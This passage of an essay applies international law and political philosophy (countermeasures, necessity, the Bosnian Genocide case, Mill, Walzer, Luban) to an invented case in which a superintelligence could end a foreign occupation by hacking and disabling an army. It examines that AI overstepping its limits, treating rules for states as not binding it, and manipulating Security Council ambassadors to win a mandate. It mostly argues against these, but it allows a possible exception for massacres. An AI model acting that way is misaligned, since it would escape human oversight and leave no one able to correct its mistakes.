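Even if a superintelligence refused every request that helped the foreign power in the invented case hold its territory, the foreign army might still be there twenty years later. In its Wall opinion, the International Court of Justice went beyond asking outsiders to refuse help. It wrote that all states must see that impediments to Palestinian self-determination come to an end, "while respecting the United Nations Charter and international law". That condition hardly restricts most governments, because they could not force an occupier out anyway, but it would place a far greater restriction on a system that could end an occupation by itself.

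### Pressure short of force

Outside states can always protest, vote, offer to mediate, or sue if a court has jurisdiction. They may also use retorsion, meaning unfriendly acts that break no obligation. The UN International Law Commission's draft commentary on state responsibility gives the withdrawal of voluntary aid as an example, and calls "sanction" an imprecise term. A ban on the occupier's copper is retorsion unless the state imposing it has promised to let the copper in. If that promise is in a trade treaty, the ban breaks the treaty and needs a legal excuse.

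The law of countermeasures can justify an otherwise unlawful act that responds to another state's breach and aims to make that state comply. The countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, according to the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, which reproduces one of the 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state directly injured by the breach may take countermeasures. But when the victim is a people without a state, there may be no directly injured state, and then only outsiders could take countermeasures for that people, if the law allows them to.

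Article 54 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) does not settle whether states that were not directly injured may take countermeasures. It preserves their right to take "lawful measures" to end a breach and obtain reparation for the victims, but that could mean only measures that would be lawful anyway. The Commission left the question open because it had found only six instances in which such states appeared to be taking countermeasures. The Commission called the practice "limited and rather embryonic", as Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) recounts.

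Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the argument. European governments froze Russian central bank assets, and a working paper of the Council of the European Union from that year acknowledged it was "less clear" how states not directly affected could respond. Chatham House found in 2024 that support for a right to take countermeasures in the general interest was growing, but that there was not yet enough evidence to establish that right. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, asks whether customary law can come from such ambiguous practice. Customary law requires states to believe that the law permits what they are doing, but a government that imposes sanctions may think, or prefer to say, that it is breaking no obligation.

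Lim and Mitchell take a more permissive view in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, arguing that current norms do not rule out countermeasures by coalitions, even without United Nations authority. They also note that many developing and non-Western states stayed out of the sanctions, often while condemning the invasion. Russia's central bank has sued Euroclear, the Belgian depository that holds frozen assets, for $229 billion in a Moscow court. Just Security reports that initial hearings took place in January 2026.

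It is safer to assume that a superintelligence is allowed to do no more than a state in the same position. It might reason that the rules for states don't concern it, since it has signed no treaties with the foreign power and so could freeze the power's reserves without breaking any or needing an excuse. Accepting that reasoning would make it freer than any government simply because nobody has yet written rules for it.

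### Force and its bloodless substitutes

The Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. Countermeasures may not involve force. The ban on force also makes conquest unlawful, so an outsider who ignores it to free one people weakens a rule that protects every other people.

A superintelligence might be able to remove an army without firing a shot, by breaking into its computers, immobilising its vehicles, disabling its radios and stopping its pay. Governments widely accept that a cyber operation counts as force if its effects resemble those of a bombing, but they have not agreed about operations that disable equipment without damaging it. Even if the plan did not count as force, it could be unlawful intervention, which means coercing a state over something it has a right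 to decide. The system's lawyer could fairly answer that no state has a right to decide to keep an unlawful garrison, but that would not excuse breaking into the defence ministry's computers in the foreign power's own capital. That intrusion would have to be justified as a countermeasure, which Article 54 does not clearly permit.

The lawyer might plead necessity instead. The International Court of Justice restated the conditions for that defence when it considered Israel's wall. The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and the state that invokes necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. An occupation that began twenty years ago is grave, but hard to call imminent. A superintelligence would have more trouble with the rule against being the sole judge, because usually no one else could check its calculations.

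| Measure | May a state that was not directly injured take it? | What the system might do |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Yes | Offer to mediate, or publish evidence of seized land |
| Retorsion | Yes | Turn down new contracts with the foreign power |
| Countermeasures | Unsettled | Break a contract, or freeze the foreign power's reserves |
| Force | Only with the Security Council's authority, or to help a state defend itself at that state's request | Attack the garrison, and perhaps disable it |

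### Capacity and duty in the Bosnian Genocide case

In 2007 the Court considered how an outsider's power affects its duties. Bosnia and Herzegovina had sued what is now Serbia for genocide in 1993, during the Bosnian war. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, when they killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys, but that Serbia was not responsible for their acts. It also found that Serbia was not an accomplice, because nobody had conclusively shown that its leaders knew of the plan to kill the men while they were supplying the killers. But Serbia had broken its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. The authorities in Belgrade could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, and the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, had pressed President Slobodan Milošević on 14 July to get aid workers into the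 town.

The Court described this as a duty of conduct. A state must use "all means reasonably available" to it, but it does not have to succeed. How much that requires depends mainly on its capacity to influence the people committing the crime, which depends on its distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. Serbia's links with the Bosnian Serbs were closer than any other state's. The duty begins when a state learns of a serious risk, or should have learned of it. Asking the United Nations to act does not fulfill the duty. A state cannot excuse itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, since several states acting together might have succeeded.

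So a more powerful state has a greater duty to prevent genocide. The Court said it was not setting a rule for other obligations, and the texts on self-determination are weaker. Parties to the Genocide Convention undertake to prevent the crime, whereas the 1970 declaration on friendly relations asks states to "promote" self-determination. Still, the Wall opinion would make more sense if the same reasoning applied to self-determination. Every government could fulfil a duty to try to end the violation in proportion to its influence, and that duty would require more of a state that arms Israel than of one that barely trades with it.

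The reasoning for stopping a massacre also applies less well to freeing an occupied people because part of the wrong done to that people is that outsiders make its decisions. Someone who stops a massacre saves the lives the killers were about to take, but an outsider who frees a people without asking makes another decision for it. Delay also does different damage, since a genocide can't be reversed but a people can still choose its status after twenty years, though that is too late for those who died in exile.

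An actor of almost unlimited capacity would strain the test further. Distance would not limit a superintelligence, and it might have links with every government on earth. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation because nobody had proved that Serbia could have averted the genocide, a defence that a superintelligence could seldom use. If it could certainly have ended an occupation within days, it would be hard to say that it had used all reasonable means when the occupation continued. Its duty to try to end violations would become a duty to succeed, for every people at once, and a system that conscientiously fulfilled that duty would end up governing the world.

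The 2007 judgment rules this out, because the Court said that a state may act only within international law and that its capacity must be judged partly by what the law allows. A more powerful actor must therefore do more by lawful means, but its power does not make other means lawful. A billionaire who opposes an unjust law can reasonably be expected to give more than a student to the campaign against it, but is no freer to bribe legislators.

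### Restraint

In the invented case, the General Assembly has now condemned the occupation by a large majority, and a permanent member has vetoed every Security Council proposal. The superintelligence could carry out the plan to disable the garrison and offer the soldiers transport home. It forecasts that the army would leave within a week and that nobody would die. The exiled council wants the army gone, but it has not seen the plan.

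In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that if foreigners win a people's freedom for them, it will have "nothing real, nothing permanent". He thought that people learn to value free institutions by making sacrifices for them, and that if they are not willing to fight for their liberty, some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away. On this view, a superintelligence that ended an occupation in a week would spare the people the struggle but also deprive them of what they would have learned from it.

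*The Moral Standing of States*, by the American political theorist Michael Walzer (1980), defends non-intervention while relying less on the value of struggle. Walzer argues that foreigners know too little about another community's history and loyalties to decide that its government has no support, so they should normally presume that it has some. He also thinks that intervention cuts short a people's own bargaining. Nicaragua's Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza government in 1978. Before they won in 1979, they had to broaden their coalition and make commitments about the kind of regime they would create. Had a foreign army rescued them in 1978, that army and its favourite faction would have settled those questions.

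A superintelligence might know far more than foreign officials do, which weakens Walzer's first argument. But he also rejects intervention in a case that involves neither ignorance nor violence. In his example, Sweden has a chemical that would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat if it were added to Algeria's water supply. It would erase their political and religious culture and leave them no sense of loss. Algeria has a brutal regime with deep local roots, and Walzer shares the Swedish values. He is still certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because the Algerians' politics belongs to them even where it violates their rights.

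The plan in the invented case differs from the chemical because it would change the occupier's behaviour without altering the people's minds. But it would still decide a good deal for them. The exiled council, the residents who stayed and the families who lost their land have not agreed on who should govern, or on what should happen to settlers living on the 20,000 seized plots. The system would choose when the army left, and if that happened within a week, whoever held the government buildings just afterwards would have a large advantage.

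Both writers, however, make exceptions for foreign rule. Mill objects only to help against native rulers. He says "the reasons themselves do not exist" when a people is fighting a "foreign yoke", because even a people devoted to freedom may be unable to defeat a much stronger nation. He thought Britain should have threatened to help Hungary when Russia joined Austria in crushing its revolt, though perhaps only alongside France, for Britain's own safety. That concern would hardly hold back a superintelligence. Walzer allows outsiders to help a nation in active revolt against an empire, and says its rebels may invite them in.

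The strongest version of restraint for this case is therefore Walzer's, under which the system would leave the garrison alone until the people had risen in large numbers and asked for help. The system might mistake fear for acceptance, and a people facing an army would have to let some of its members die to show that the rest wanted to be free. If restraint were the wrong choice, the people and other governments could still act or ask the system to reconsider, but the people could not recover the years they had lived under the garrison.

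In the same essay, Mill excluded "barbarians" from the rule and gave them no rights as nations except to treatment that would make them fit to become nations. The General Assembly rejected this view in 1960. A superintelligence that compared human politics with its own abilities could apply the same reasoning to all of humanity.

### Rescue

The philosopher David Luban rejects Walzer's starting point. He holds that states have rights only because human beings do, so outsiders owe non-intervention only to legitimate states. By Walzer's account, Luban would allow war, subject to proportionality, to defend "socially basic human rights", which are rights to subsistence and to security, including security against one's own government. Belonging to a historic community does little for a villager whom soldiers beat, and in *The Romance of the Nation State*, his reply to Walzer, Luban calls the unified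 nation-state a myth that hides violence, repression and class conflict.

For Luban, proportionality is the main limit on intervention. Wars kill people, often the people they are meant to save, and a rescue that kills 10,000 people to prevent 300 deaths would fail the test. The plan in the invented case would pass easily. If the garrison shoots dead 30 protesters in an ordinary year and the deadlock lasts ten more years, as diplomats expect, waiting would lead to about 300 deaths and the plan to none. The plan would also return exiled families' farms ten years sooner. Anyone who wants the system to wait has to explain to the families of those 300 people why a veto, or the value of political struggle, mattered more than their relatives' lives.

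Walzer asks who would receive such a licence to intervene, and why. He argues that rights are partly a way of distributing the authority to decide, and that someone who enforces another people's rights without its consent takes some of that authority. The plan's defenders can reply that the foreign power took that authority first. They can also have the system show the plan to the exiled council and proceed only if the council agrees. This would greatly improve the plan. It would not give the system any legal right to break into the foreign power's defence ministry, but Luban's argument is not mainly about existing law.

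The plan's weak point is the forecast that it would be bloodless, which holds only if soldiers without radios or pay go home. Some may loot or shoot instead. Even a very reliable system would make mistakes if it acted often enough. If it judged 20 such disputes independently and was right 95 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one wrong intervention would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Foreign armies make mistakes more often than that, but people can resist them, and voters at home can recall them. Nobody could resist a system able to disable any army in a week. If it removed the wrong one, only the system could correct the mistake, and it would have to rely on the same judgment that had failed.

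Success would also change how other governments behaved. After watching one army disappear, every state with a disputed border would know it could keep its forces only as long as the system approved. Some would settle their disputes, which might be good. Others would try to disconnect from the system or attack it, and people who depended on its hospitals would suffer.

### A collective mandate

The Court told outsiders what they owe and left the means of ending the violation to the United Nations. Under the same division, the system in the invented case would show its plan to the Council and the people's representatives, and would not disable anything unless the Council authorised it.

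Requiring a mandate makes sense even if the United Nations is not wise, because an actor that needs one has to give reasons to people who can say no. Some of them will know things the actor has overlooked, and others will distrust it, which is useful when a forecast may be wrong. The body that grants the mandate can limit the action, for example to one garrison and one month, and demand a way to stop it partway through. Few people could check a superintelligence's actions afterward, so the chance to object beforehand would be especially valuable.

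A strict mandate rule can lead to deadlock, because the member that casts the veto may be the occupier or its ally. South Africa stayed in Namibia for nineteen years after the Court told it to leave. One government's vote could keep two million people under foreign rule even when a harmless remedy was available. The Council can also give a bad mandate, such as one that removes the garrison but gives the territory's copper to a neighbour. If that mandate is open-ended, it may be hard to correct, because a permanent member can veto any attempt to end it. Any authorisation should therefore expire unless the Council renews it.

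A superintelligence should respond to the deadlock by making its case in public, in the same words to everyone, and leaving the bargaining to governments. It might be tempted to work out which promise or fear would move each ambassador, and could obtain the votes in an afternoon that way. The mandate would then be formally valid, but the system would have controlled the people who were supposed to check it.

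### What the system could do during a deadlock

When a veto prevents the Council from acting on a threat to peace, the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution allows the Assembly to meet in emergency session and recommend collective measures. The Assembly used such a session to request the Wall opinion. The resolution mentions armed force, but lawyers dispute whether the Assembly can authorise force that the Charter would otherwise forbid. In the invented case, the Assembly has so far only issued a condemnation, which does not authorise force.

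It could ask the system for a great deal of help that needs no special authority. The system could draft a withdrawal timetable that addressed the foreign power's security fears, help United Nations inspectors check each stage, and map the minefields. If governments banned the territory's copper, it could trace shipments that sellers had relabelled. The copper brings in $2 billion a year. Suppose the garrison costs $1.9 billion a year. If the states that buy 60 per cent of the copper banned it and nobody else bought their share, revenue would fall to $800 million, and the foreign power's taxpayers would have to pay $1.1 billion a year to keep the army there. New buyers would probably reduce that gap, but the ban would still put pressure on the foreign power, and governments could lift it if it hurt the wrong people.

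This is slower than the plan, and some of the 300 people would die in the meantime. It is still the better course while the occupation continues as it has for twenty years. The people, the Assembly and other governments can still press the system to do more if it does too little. But if it wrongly removes an army, it will have shown them that their objections cannot stop it, and they may be unable to correct its next mistake.

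The case for acting becomes stronger if the garrison begins killing thousands of people. Walzer accepts intervention against massacre, enslavement and mass expulsion, and Luban's argument supports it even more strongly. Only a strict mandate rule would make the system wait for the Council, and that rule is very hard to defend if it means allowing another Srebrenica when the system could jam the killers' weapons. Current law would probably condemn the jamming if it amounted to force. If designers allowed an exception anyway, it should cover only killing that outsiders can verify for themselves, because otherwise the system could call any occupation a massacre. The exception should also end when the killing does. The system could keep the weapons jammed while United Nations monitors arrived, but it would have to let the people who live there and those who fled decide who governs the territory.
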